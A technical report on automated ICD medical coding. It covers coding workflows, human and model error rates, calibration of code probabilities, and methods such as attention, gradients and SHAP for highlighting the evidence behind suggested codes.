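# Automated medical coding as decision support: what highlighted evidence can and cannot tell clinicians

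## What medical coding is and who does it

Medical coding means turning what clinicians write about a patient into standard labels, called medical codes, for diagnoses and procedures. Diagnosis codes usually come from a version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. In the tenth revision, ICD-10, a code begins with a letter and two digits, and most codes have another character after a decimal point. For example, J15 stands for bacterial pneumonia, and J15.1 for pneumonia due to the bacterium *Pseudomonas*. Countries extend the list for their own use. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) puts the American version at roughly 72,000 billable diagnosis codes, to which American coders add about 10,000 procedure codes from a separate system.

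Nobody remembers that many codes. Software helps people search for them, and models can now also read the note and propose codes. This report calls each proposed code a suggestion, and the clinician or professional coder who decides what to do with it the reviewer. Some systems also mark words in the note as the reason for a suggestion, and these marked words are the highlight. A highlight may well save the reviewer some reading, but whether it helps the reviewer catch a wrong code is a separate and harder question.

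### From the note to the codes

Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*, describe the usual sequence for an American hospital stay. During the stay, staff file test reports and other documents in the electronic record. At discharge, the attending doctor writes a summary of the diagnoses and treatment. A clinical coder then reads the record and assigns ICD codes. The hospital groups these codes into a Diagnosis Related Group (DRG), a category whose payment rate reflects the average resources its patients need.

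Whoever assigns the codes must judge which condition is the main one, which others belong on the list, and how specific each code can be. The Office of the Auditor General of Norway's *Investigation of medical coding practice within the health enterprises*, published in March 2017, sets out the Norwegian rules. The main condition is the one the treatment was mainly for. If several qualify, the doctor picks the one that used the most medical resources. Other conditions are listed only if they mattered during the stay, so an old or chronic illness that had no bearing on the care is left out.

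The patient record also has to support the code. For example, a patient on a drip may be dehydrated, or the doctor may only want to prevent dehydration, so Norwegian guidance does not accept fluids on the medication list as grounds for the dehydration code. The doctor must have written that the patient was dehydrated, and the auditors also looked for signs in the record that the condition had changed the patient's care.

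Payment is the best-known use of the finished codes, but they have many others. Jacobsson and Serdén (2013) explain in *Kodningskvalitet i patientregistret* that Sweden's national patient register is used for official statistics, epidemiological research, comparisons between regions and the formula that evens out funding between them. The Norwegian health ministry tracks 73 national quality indicators that draw on coded data.

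Coding is less closely linked to later care. Norwegian rules tell doctors to describe the diagnosis in their own clinical words in the discharge summary, because the official text of a code exists for statisticians and often makes little sense in clinical care. However, *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), a trial of a coding tool in Norway and Sweden, links poor documentation to inappropriate treatment and follow-up.

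### Who assigns the codes

In the United States and the United Kingdom, coding is a profession with its own advanced training. Chomutare and colleagues write that in Scandinavia, junior doctors commonly do the coding and medical secretaries check it. In Norwegian hospitals, an experienced doctor is also supposed to countersign the discharge summary, and "code controllers" in the department are supposed to check the codes afterwards.

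These checks are limited by doctors' own knowledge of the coding rules. The Office of the Auditor General of Norway asked doctors across the country how they would choose a main condition if several seemed equally suitable. Of the 635 who answered, 56% correctly chose the condition that took the most resources, 26% chose the most serious condition, and 16% chose the one that had brought the patient in. Consultants, who normally do the countersigning, made as many mistakes on the coding questions as interns did. Asked about the causes of coding errors, 79% of doctors cited insufficient training and 72% cited lack of time.

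The treating doctor does have one advantage over a professional coder, who usually has only the record. The doctor has met the patient and knows whether the drip treated dehydration or prevented it. But the rules tie every code to what the record documents, so this knowledge helps with coding only if the doctor writes it down. When a doctor codes from memory, nobody else can verify the code. The Norwegian auditors struck out a large number of such codes, and thought that many could probably have stayed if the doctor had written down why the condition mattered. A highlight, like a coder, is limited to what somebody wrote in the record.

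### What a reviewer can do with a suggestion

The American Health Information Management Association, in a definition that Chomutare and colleagues quote, describes computer-assisted coding as software that generates codes for people to review and validate. In their trial the tool, Easy-ICD, offered five to seven suggestions for each note, and the researchers logged whether participants accepted, modified or ignored them. In ordinary work a reviewer has rather more choices:

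- accept the suggestion as it stands;
- reject it, because the record does not support it or because the condition played no part in this stay;
- replace it with a more specific code, where the record allows one;
- add a correct code that the system did not suggest;
- ask the author of the note to clarify it before anyone records a code.

Sometimes the only proper choice for a coder is to query the doctor who wrote the note, an option people tend to forget. In a sample query reproduced by the Office of the Auditor General of Norway, a code controller had noticed *E. coli* in a patient's sputum sample. Bacteria in a sample are not a diagnosis, so the controller asked the doctor whether J15.5, pneumonia due to *E. coli*, would fit better, and invited the doctor to disagree. A treating clinician who reviews suggested codes can settle such a point alone and amend the note, while a coder has to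 write to a busy doctor and wait for a reply.

A doctor's answer to a controller's query may not be worth much, because many doctors told the auditors that they just reply "OK" without looking at the query in detail. This habit makes over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, more likely. (Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.) Here the queries came from a colleague rather than an AI, and the doctors were short of time.

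### How often people code wrongly

Estimates of human error vary enormously, largely because the people doing the checking counted different things.

| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobsson and Serdén | Swedish inpatient stays for cancer treatment, 2011 | 22% broke the rule for choosing the main diagnosis |
| Office of the Auditor General of Norway | About 300 pneumonia admissions at ten hospitals, in an investigation covering 2015–2016 | 41% had a wrong main condition |
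| Office of the Auditor General of Norway | 300 hip replacement admissions, same investigation | 5% had a wrong main condition; a further 14% had an error only in the fourth character |
| Gan and colleagues, citing a 2012 review | 32 UK studies | Median accuracy 83.2%, range 50% to 98% |
| Gan and colleagues, citing a UK study | 50 episodes of care | 54% of episodes had exactly the right set of codes |

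Both Scandinavian findings are also cited less precisely. When a patient comes in only for chemotherapy or radiotherapy, Swedish rules make the treatment the main diagnosis and the tumour a secondary one. Jacobsson and Serdén found that hospitals had not followed this rule in 22% of stays with a registered cancer treatment. Chomutare and colleagues report this more broadly, as 22% of main diagnoses being wrong in hospital cancer care. Jacobsson and Serdén checked the register without opening patient records, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of these patients had some other disease. They also mention an earlier and larger validation of the inpatient register, which found a high positive predictive value for most of the diagnoses it covered, meaning that patients with a given code generally did have the condition.

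The Norwegian figure is more worrying, and it comes from a review of actual records. Chomutare and colleagues give it as up to 40% for lung diseases in records from 2017, but the audit covered pneumonia, and 2017 is the year it was published. In 16% of the pneumonia admissions, the record described something other than pneumonia as the main condition. In another 25%, the patient did have pneumonia but the code misstated the cause, for instance by leaving the microbe unspecified when the record pointed to bacteria. Hospitals varied widely, with a wrong main condition in 5 of 28 pneumonia admissions at Stavanger and 18 of 29 at Ålesund. The auditors said the sample was too limited, on its own, to support general conclusions about Norwegian coding.

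The secondary diagnoses were worse. The auditors found no basis in the record for 37% of those reported for pneumonia patients and 58% of those reported for hip replacement patients. They also found conditions that the hospitals should have reported but did not, including 172 among the pneumonia patients. A tool that only helped reviewers remove wrong codes would not correct these omissions.

Chomutare and colleagues suggest that Scandinavia's problems are partly due to its lack of a coding profession. This is plausible, but the figures can't confirm that professional coders do better than junior doctors. Some of the UK studies checked only the first three characters of each code, while most also checked the fourth, and a range of 50% to 98% is wide enough to hide almost any difference between countries.

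### When competent coders disagree

To calculate any of these error rates, researchers compare the codes from a model or a reviewer with a reference standard, the set of codes they treat as correct. Precision is the share of suggested codes that are correct, and recall is the share of correct codes that the system suggested. If the reference standard for a note has four codes and a system suggests five, three of which match, precision is 60% and recall is 75%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 67%. The Jaccard score, a stricter measure, divides the number of matching codes by the number of distinct codes across both lists, here three out of six, or 50%.

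Shing and colleagues at Amazon used the Jaccard score to measure agreement between two teams of people who had independently coded the same 110 outpatient notes from ACI-Bench, a public collection. The teams agreed on 73% of codes. Two clinical coders then reviewed every code and judged 202 of one team's 225 codes and 197 of the other's 228 to be defensible. Removing the indefensible codes raised agreement only to 77%.

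In one note, for example, both teams coded the patient's constipation, but one used the code for an unspecified type and the other used a more specific code. One team also added a code recording that the patient had not had a COVID-19 vaccination, while the other added a code for the patient's quadriplegia. The two lists had no code in common, yet the auditor judged all four codes defensible.

Shing and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to "coding style", meaning a coder's or hospital's habits about how much to code and how much documentation to require. Another of their notes describes a man with worsening heart failure who also has diabetes, depression and acid reflux. Some coders record only the chief complaint and would list just heart failure, while others record every documented problem and would list all four.

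The researchers probably attribute a little too much of the disagreement to style. Their auditors judged the codes that each team had written down, so a code that one team had wrongly left out would still count as disagreement after the audit. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore come from omissions. The teams also worked differently, since one had two coders per note and a procedure for resolving their differences, while the other relied on a single coder. When the researchers scored each team's habits on a ten-part scale, the two profiles were nearly identical, so this particular disagreement remains largely unexplained.

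A second experiment gives stronger evidence for the role of habit. Shing and colleagues gave a language model a written description of a dataset's coding habits, which they had estimated from other encounters in that dataset. The model's F1 rose from 47.7% to 69.6% against one team's codes and from 45.8% to 65.9% against the other's. Its medical knowledge had not changed, so much of its apparent error had come from following different conventions. On inpatient records from an American hospital database, however, adding the description lowered F1 from 48.8% to 46.1%. The researchers suspect that their scale fits these records badly because they built it on outpatient notes with two or three codes each, while an inpatient stay has fourteen or fifteen.

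Hospital stays leave at least as much room for judgement. According to SKDE's *Metodiske betraktninger rundt bruk av diagnosekoder i NPR*, a methods note on using Norway's national register, several diagnoses may fit as the main one after a long and complicated stay, and there is wide latitude in choosing secondary diagnoses.

This makes it hard to say whether a suggestion is right or wrong. If one of the two ACI-Bench teams had been a model and the other the reference standard, an agreement of 73% would have given the model an F1 of about 84% at most, and many of its "errors" would have been codes that a professional auditor accepts. The same problem affects studies of reviewers. In the trial by Chomutare and colleagues, one senior Swedish coder set the reference standard for all 20 notes, consulting a Norwegian colleague on the difficult ones. A participant who accepts a suggestion missing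 from such a standard looks over-reliant, but may have chosen a code that another, equally competent coder would accept. The Norwegian auditors set a firmer standard by having two teams assess every admission separately and then compare their results until they agreed completely, but the final agreement does not show how often the teams had differed at first.

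## How a model suggests codes and where it goes wrong

Coding models learn from notes that people have already coded, so they also learn those coders' habits and omissions. Many published models are classifiers, which calculate a probability for every code on a fixed list. Newer systems use large language models that write codes as text, sometimes in several stages of searching and checking. The newer systems are often more accurate, but none yet produces a list that a reviewer could safely sign without reading it.

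### From the note to a probability for each code

Huang, Tsai and Chen (2022), in *PLM-ICD*, described a classifier that researchers still use as a baseline in 2026. It starts from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned the patterns of biomedical text. The software first breaks the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Language models of this type typically accept 512 tokens at once, but an average note in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from one American hospital, has about 2,000. PLM-ICD therefore cuts the note into consecutive segments of $c$ tokens, where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$:

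$$s_i = \{t_j \mid c \cdot i \le j < c \cdot (i+1)\}$$

The language model encodes each segment on its own. It turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and the words around it. Joining the results gives a matrix $\mathbf{H}$ with one column for each token in the note:

$$\mathbf{H} = \mathrm{concat}(\mathrm{PLM}(s_1), \dots, \mathrm{PLM}(s_{|s|}))$$

A cut can fall in an awkward place. If one segment ends with "no sign of" and the next begins with "pneumonia", the vector for "pneumonia" carries no trace of the negation. Gomes, Coutinho and Martins (2024), in *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings*, limited such losses in a similar classifier by making neighbouring segments overlap. Discarding text altogether does more harm. When Huang and colleagues cut each note down to 512 words, the micro F1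 of an older classifier fell from 57.5% to 47.3%. (Micro F1 pools all the coding decisions in a test, so common codes dominate it.)

Next, PLM-ICD weights the tokens separately for each code, because the words that matter for pneumonia are seldom the ones that matter for a hip fracture. $\mathbf{V}$ and $\mathbf{W}$ below are matrices of numbers that the model learns in training:

$$\mathbf{Z} = \tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{H}), \qquad \mathbf{A} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{Z}), \qquad \mathbf{D} = \mathbf{H}\mathbf{A}^\top$$

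The softmax function turns each row of $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{Z}$ into positive weights that add up to one. Row $i$ of $\mathbf{A}$ holds each token's weight for code $i$, and $\mathbf{D}_i$ is the average of the token vectors using those weights. Some systems highlight the tokens with the largest weights, although a token with a large weight did not necessarily have a large effect on the output.

Finally, the model compares $\mathbf{D}_i$ with a vector $\mathbf{L}_i$ that it has learned for the code, and converts the resulting score into a probability between 0 and 1:

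$$p_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\langle \mathbf{L}_i, \mathbf{D}_i \rangle), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose a note describes pneumonia due to *Pseudomonas*, and the model gives J15.1 a score of 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.80. If the threshold $t$ is 0.5, the model suggests J15.1 and leaves out every code with a probability below 0.5.

In training, the model adjusts its numbers to reduce the following loss, where $y_i$ is 1 if a coder recorded code $i$ for the note and 0 otherwise:

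$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathbf{y}|}\sum_{i}\left(y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right)$$

The training loss contains no information about which passage justified a code, so the model has to learn the link between words and codes from thousands of examples. It also scores each code separately, without checking one suggestion against another, so it can suggest two codes that the coding rules do not allow together.

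People choose the threshold, and the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If showing a wrong code does harm $c_w$ and missing a correct one does harm $c_m$, a code is worth suggesting when its probability exceeds $c_w/(c_w+c_m)$. For example, if missing a correct code is four times as harmful as showing a wrong one, the threshold should be 0.2. Gan and colleagues found that many studies use 0.5 for every code without giving a reason. In a 2023 benchmark, Edin and colleagues instead picked the single threshold that gave the highest micro F1, which improved most models but still treated all mistakes as equally harmful.

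### Models that write codes as text

A generative model produces its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer $y$ for a note $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Unlike a classifier, a generative model can consider the codes it has already written when it chooses the next one. It can also put them in order, which matters because the main diagnosis largely determines payment. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, trained several such models on about 100,000 discharge summaries from a university hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Their best model, BioMistral, has seven billion parameters and writes the main diagnosis separately from the other codes.

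General-purpose language models without this training sometimes invent codes that do not exist. Software can catch these by checking the official list, but that check won't detect a real code for the wrong condition.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, trained a model of similar size to write the supporting passage before the code. In the first stage, the model learned to match about 200,000 short phrases to codes. Another language model had extracted many of these phrases from coded notes and made up others for codes with few examples. In the second stage, the model learned from 248 complete notes with marked evidence.

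Other systems divide the work into stages. In a typical design, a language model extracts phrases that describe conditions, a search tool retrieves candidate codes for each phrase, and the language model then proposes codes from the candidates and checks them against the note. Developers can inspect each stage when something goes wrong. But if the search misses the right code, a later check of the candidates cannot recover it.

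Zhang and colleagues compared several designs on two sets of notes, counting predictions over the full American list of diagnosis codes.

| System | Design | F1, outpatient notes (ACI) | F1, intensive care notes (MDACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | Classifier | 21.0% | 54.8% |
| MedCodER with GPT-5 | Staged | 62.0% | 40.0% |
| CLH with GPT-5 | Staged | 57.2% | 46.0% |
| ICDAgent | Two specially trained language models | 46.6% | 50.9% |
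| Zhang and colleagues' model | Evidence first, then code | 67.3% | 57.2% |

The old classifier beats both GPT-5 systems on the intensive care notes but does very badly on the outpatient ones. Zhang and colleagues' model leads on both, but the comparison somewhat favors it. Its 248 training notes came from the same two collections as the test notes, so it could have learned their coding habits, while the staged GPT-5 systems had no such training. Shing and colleagues showed that such habits can change F1 a great deal.

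The same researchers found that splitting the task into stages had little benefit by itself. They ran several methods on 1,093 notes from five collections, all with Claude Opus 4.8. A single plain prompt reached an average F1 of 41.8%, a two-step pipeline 39.0% and a pipeline with a verification step 42.5%. A more carefully written single prompt scored higher than all three, at 49.5%. Verification may still be useful for other reasons, but it doesn't guarantee a more accurate list of codes.

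### The same model at a second hospital

Dai and colleagues tested nine models on 10,688 discharge summaries from late 2024, which coding specialists had worked on during a trial at the Kaohsiung hospital. The best version of BioMistral had a precision of 80.7%, a recall of 75.2% and an F1 of 77.9%. The researchers also ran the models, without retraining, on records from a hospital in Taitung, in eastern Taiwan, where BioMistral's precision was 68.5%, its recall 59.4% and its F1 63.6%.

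With these figures, if a note at the trial hospital has twelve correct codes, the model suggests about nine of them (12 × 0.752) and misses three. Correct codes make up 80.7% of its suggestions, so the list has about eleven entries, and two of them are wrong.

| Note with twelve correct codes | Trial hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Correct codes suggested | 9 | 7 |
| Wrong codes suggested | 2 | 3 |
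| Correct codes missing | 3 | 5 |
| Length of the list | 11 | 10 |

A reviewer at either hospital would see a list of ten or eleven plausible codes, and couldn't tell from its length that the second hospital's list is considerably worse. At the trial hospital, a reviewer who caught every wrong suggestion but did nothing else would still record only nine of the twelve codes. The model doesn't suggest the other three, so it highlights no evidence for them, and the reviewer has to read the note to find them.

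These are averages, and real errors are likely to cluster in the difficult notes. Even so, completely correct lists may be rare. Gan and colleagues report that none of six older classifiers got the full set of codes right for more than 1.1% of hospital stays in the MIMIC databases. Those patients had been in intensive care or arrived as emergencies, so results should be better for simpler cases.

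The trial could have made BioMistral look a little better than it was. Many of the coders had suggestions on screen, and if the codes they recorded served as the reference standard, any wrong suggestion they accepted would count as correct. The effect is probably small, because the model's F1 was even higher, at 79.8%, on records from 2019–2021, before the hospital introduced AI suggestions.

Dai and colleagues offer several reasons for the drop at the second hospital. Doctors in Kaohsiung usually list the conditions that need codes under the discharge diagnosis, while those in Taitung spread the relevant details over several sections. The mix of conditions also differs between the two regions. The researchers mention the model's limit on text length too, but this can't explain the drop, since they report that every Taitung summary was well below that limit.

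The paper concludes that generative models of BioMistral's size are markedly more robust than older designs. This is true when the comparison is with a plain BERT classifier, whose precision fell from 87.5% to 13.7%, but much less so with PLM-ICD. PLM-ICD's F1 was 57.3% in Taitung. The published table gives 67.8% for the trial hospital, but the precision and recall in the same row imply about 70%. On either figure, PLM-ICD lost no more points than BioMistral, although BioMistral was the better model at both hospitals.

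A change from inpatient to outpatient care can lower a model's scores even more. In the tests by Shing and colleagues, PLM-ICD scored 50.1% on inpatient records and between 11% and 30% on four sets of outpatient notes. The table from Zhang and colleagues also shows PLM-ICD doing poorly on outpatient notes, and their underlying figures help explain why. Its recall was 65.2% but its precision was only 12.5%, so it suggested about five codes for every one in the reference standard. It had learned mostly from hospital patients with long lists of diagnoses, and it also suggested long lists for outpatients with minor problems such as a sore elbow.

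Some published scores cover only the 50 most common codes, which avoids these problems. BioMistral's F1 on that easier task was 92.0% at the trial hospital. However, these codes make up only about a third of code assignments in MIMIC-III, and Gan and colleagues found that every stay in that dataset had at least one code outside the top 50.

### Common types of error

Dai and colleagues describe the errors they saw but don't count them, so their study cannot show which type is the most common. Other work does show the scale of the problem with rare codes. Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *Bridging the Version Gap*, counted about 26,000 different ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, and 69.6% of them occurred fewer than ten times. On these rare codes, a simple classifier had a micro F1 of 8.4%. Adding older records with ICD-9 codes to the training data raised it to 10.7%, which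 is a large relative gain, but the model is still close to useless for such codes.

Overall scores hide this weakness. PLM-ICD's micro F1 on the 8,000 or so more frequent codes in MIMIC-IV is 58.5%, but its macro F1, which gives every code equal weight, is only 21.1%. A model also tends to replace a rare code with another code. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) describes a staged system that calls a language model only for some predictions. When this system got a code from a rare ICD-10 letter group wrong, it often chose one from a common group instead. A reviewer may find such an error harder to notice than a missing code, because a common diagnosis rarely looks out of place.

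Some codes never appear in the training data. A classifier can't suggest a code that is not on its list, and American authorities revise the diagnosis codes every year. Generative models could in principle write any code, but those in the Taiwanese study also failed on new ones. For example, they did not produce Z86.16, for a personal history of COVID-19, because it never appeared in their training records. The trial ended early when Taiwan moved to a new version of the code set. One possible remedy is to train on made-up phrases, as Zhang and colleagues did. They report that their model could apply codes it had learned only from phrases to full notes.

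Another common mistake is to get the condition right but the anatomical site wrong. Neighbouring codes often differ only in the body part or side, so most of the relevant words fit all of them. In surgical cases, the deciding detail may appear only in the operation note. A model or human coder with only the discharge summary then has to guess or use a less specific code.

Models can also code a patient's past conditions as if they were current. A history section mixes conditions that affected the present stay with old ones that should not be coded. Dai and colleagues found that adding the history section to the discharge diagnosis improved F1 more than adding any other section, but they warn that relying on it could add codes that the coding rules do not allow. They base this warning on the rules, not on a measured increase in errors, and in their main model precision and recall both rose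 as they added sections.

Even BioMistral sometimes suggested codes for both a disease and a symptom explained by that disease, such as pneumonia and cough. The note supports each code, but recording both is a mistake. This error is unsurprising in a classifier, which predicts each code separately. Generative models can in theory avoid it, because the disease code is already part of the text when they generate the next one, but the Taiwanese results show that they do not always do so.

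A last type of error comes from the training data. MIMIC-IV's notes are discharge summaries, but the hospital's coders also used other documents. Zhang and colleagues point out that many recorded codes therefore have no support in the available text. A model trained on these notes and codes may learn to suggest a code because it is common among similar patients, even when nothing in the note justifies it. If the system has to highlight evidence for that suggestion, it will mark a passage that doesn't support the code.

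### What a probability says about a suggestion

A classifier's probability estimates how often coders recorded a code for notes like this one, rather than how likely the patient is to have the condition. The two differ when coders miss things. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, estimated that coders had under-coded the most frequent conditions by up to 35% in MIMIC-III, a database still used for training. Suppose coders leave out a condition in one of every three notes that clearly support it. A model that has learned their behaviour perfectly will give the code a probability of about 67% in such notes, even though all of them should have the code.

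A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed rates. With $S$ as the model's probability and $Y$ equal to 1 when the code is present, *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) defines perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S] = S$$

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the suggestions it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. If a code applies to 10% of patients, a model that gives it a probability of 10% for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the patients who should get the code from those who shouldn't.

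Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins of similar probability. They compare the average probability in each bin with the actual rate, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the formula for this expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

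Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average probability in the bin. For a single medical code, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of notes in the bin that actually have the code.

This measure can be misleading for medical coding, because almost every code is absent from almost every note. For example, a model might give one code a probability of 90% in 20 of 1,000 notes and be right in only 12 of them, or 60%. In the other 980 notes, it gives a probability of 1%, which matches the actual rate. The calibration error is 20/1,000 × 0.30, or 0.6 percentage points. That looks excellent, but the reviewer sees only the 20 suggestions, and their probabilities are 30 points too high.

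In 2024, Gomes and colleagues tested seven versions of their classifier on 3,681 codes and found average calibration errors of 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points. For the most frequent tenth of the codes, the errors were between about 0.7 and 1.7 points, and in a separate test with just the 50 most common codes, they averaged 2.6 to 6 points. The rarest codes had the smallest errors in the 3,681-code test. This is no reason to trust suggestions of rare codes, since a model that always gives a rare code a probability of zero will have almost no calibration error and will never suggest it.

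The design of a model can also inflate its probabilities. One version by Gomes and colleagues scored each segment of a note separately and kept the highest score for each code. The researchers suspect that this pushes probabilities up. A long note gives the model many chances to produce one score that is too high by accident. More recent systems still have this problem. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, confidence was higher on average for correct predictions than for wrong ones, but at some confidence levels it did not match how often the predictions were correct.

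Developers can often correct the probabilities afterwards. Using coded notes that the model did not train on, they compare its probabilities with how often the codes were actually assigned, and fit a function that converts the first into the second. If only 60% of notes with a raw score of 90% have the code, the system would display 60%. The correction holds only while the notes and coding habits stay similar. BioMistral's suggestions were right 81% of the time at one Taiwanese hospital and 69% at the other, so a confidence score that was accurate on average at the first could easily be 12 points too high at the second. A hospital that buys a coding tool would need to check the probabilities against its own records, and again when the codes change.

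Generative models add a difficulty because they do not calculate a separate probability for each code. Developers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens that make up a code, but the result depends on the order in which the model lists the codes and on which codes it has already listed. A code may get a low value only because the model was likely to write another correct code first.

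## How highlights are computed and whether they reflect the model's reasoning

Two systems can suggest the same code for the same note but highlight different words, because systems can compute highlights in several ways. Most use feature attribution methods, which score every token for each code and highlight the tokens with the highest scores. A language model can instead quote the note or write out a reason.

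A highlight is faithful if it accurately shows which words drove the model's output. It can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. Tests on coding classifiers suggest that the better attribution methods find many of the words that affect the model's output. There is much less evidence on whether the quotations language models give to support their codes are faithful.

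### Attention weights

Highlighting takes the least computation when it reuses the attention weights with which a classifier such as PLM-ICD averages its token vectors for each code. Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, found that most earlier studies of explainable coding used these weights as scores without comparing them with any other method. They tested a slightly modified PLM-ICD and used the weight $A_{jn}$ as the attention score of token $n$ for code $j$.

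However, the weight applies to a token's vector, which by this stage also holds information about the surrounding words. The vector for a full stop may carry most of what the model has gathered about the diagnosis before it. If so, a large weight on the full stop lets the model use that information, but the reviewer sees a highlighted full stop.

In tests by Edin and colleagues, attention often ranked tokens without any letters or digits among the most important. These tokens made up 32.2% of the text in the test notes but only 5.8% of the passages that human coders had marked as evidence. Attention rollout tries to solve this problem by multiplying the weights through all the layers of the model, to trace each vector back to the original words. It did much worse than plain attention in their tests.

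### Gradients and AttInGrad

Gradient methods go back to the vectors that enter the model, before it has mixed the words together. The gradient shows how quickly the output would change if one of these input numbers changed slightly. With $\mathbf{x}_n$ as the input vector for token $n$ and $f_j$ as the model's output for code $j$, the input times gradient score is

$$s_{jn} = \left\lVert \mathbf{x}_n \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial \mathbf{x}_n} \right\rVert_2$$

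The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors element by element, and the double bars give the length of the result. A length is never negative, so the score shows how strongly a word affects the output but not in which direction. The word "denies" in "denies chest pain" can get a high score for a chest pain code even though the word lowers that code's probability.

Gradients also describe only tiny changes. If a note mentions pneumonia four times, the model may already be so sure of the code that a small change to any one mention makes almost no difference, and all four get low scores. Integrated gradients, a more expensive variant, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input $\mathbf{b}$ to the real one:

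$$(\mathbf{x}_n-\mathbf{b}_n)\odot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial \mathbf{x}_n}\bigl(\mathbf{b}+\alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and input times gradient often went wrong on different tokens. They therefore multiplied the two scores and called the result AttInGrad:

$$\mathrm{AttInGrad}_{jn} = A_{jn}\cdot\left\lVert \mathbf{x}_n \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial \mathbf{x}_n} \right\rVert_2$$

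A token's product is high only if both its scores are fairly high. The made-up numbers below illustrate this for J15.1, the code for pneumonia due to *Pseudomonas*, in a very short note.

| Token | Attention | Input times gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| due | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| to | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Pseudomonas | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| . | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
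| Afebrile | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.030 |

Attention alone ranks the full stop first. Input times gradient gives a fairly high score to "afebrile", which means the patient has no fever. AttInGrad, the product of the two, gives both tokens low scores. When the researchers set all punctuation scores to zero, AttInGrad still matched human evidence slightly better than attention did, so its benefit isn't limited to removing punctuation.

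### Deleting words

A more direct way to find out whether a word matters is to remove it and run the model again. In the simplest version, known as occlusion, the score of a token is the drop in the output:

$$s_{jn} = f_j(\mathbf{x}) - f_j(\mathbf{x}\setminus n)$$

Occlusion needs 2,001 runs of the model for a 2,000-token note, one for the full note and one for each deleted token. It also fails when the same evidence appears more than once in the note, because deleting one mention of pneumonia leaves the others in place.

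LIME deals with repetition by deleting many random sets of tokens. It then fits a simple linear model to the results. If $z_n$ is 1 when a sample keeps token $n$ and 0 when it doesn't, LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Bigl(f_j(\mathbf{x}_z)-w_0-\sum_n w_n z_n\Bigr)^2$$

where $\pi(z)$ sets how much each sample counts. The weight $w_n$ becomes the score of token $n$.

SHAP borrows an idea from game theory, where the Shapley value shares out a payment among players according to what each adds to every possible team. Here the tokens are the players and the model's output is the payment:

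$$\phi_n = \sum_{S \subseteq T\setminus\{n\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\bigl[f_j(S\cup\{n\})-f_j(S)\bigr]$$

$T$ is the set of all $N$ tokens in the note. An exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of $T$, and there are $2^N$ subsets. For a note with 2,000 tokens, that number has more than 600 digits. KernelSHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets, much as LIME does.

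Even the estimates are slow to compute for clinical notes, because fitting a linear model with thousands of weights takes many samples, and each code has different weights. Software can in principle reuse the same runs for all codes, since a classifier outputs every probability at once, but if it explains each code separately, a note with twelve suggestions takes twelve times as many runs. Edin and colleagues report that LIME and KernelSHAP took around 45 minutes per note on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. Their 61 test notes would therefore take about 46 hours for one trained model, and about 95 days for all 50 models in the study. They tried the deletion methods on only one model, where neither LIME nor KernelSHAP matched human evidence as well as AttInGrad did. Attention takes almost no extra computation, and input times gradient needs just one extra backward calculation per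 code.

### From scores to highlighted words

The system highlights text whose score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 on the AttInGrad column above, it would highlight only "pneumonia" and "Pseudomonas". A threshold of 0.02 would add "afebrile". Many words span several tokens, so the system also needs a rule for highlighting whole words, or it may highlight just the middle of "Pseudomonas".

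Edin and colleagues chose the threshold whose highlights best matched the evidence marked by humans in a separate set of 60 notes. They describe their approach as unsupervised because the model never trains on marked evidence, but choosing the threshold still requires some. A hospital without marked notes would have to borrow a threshold from elsewhere or pick one by eye.

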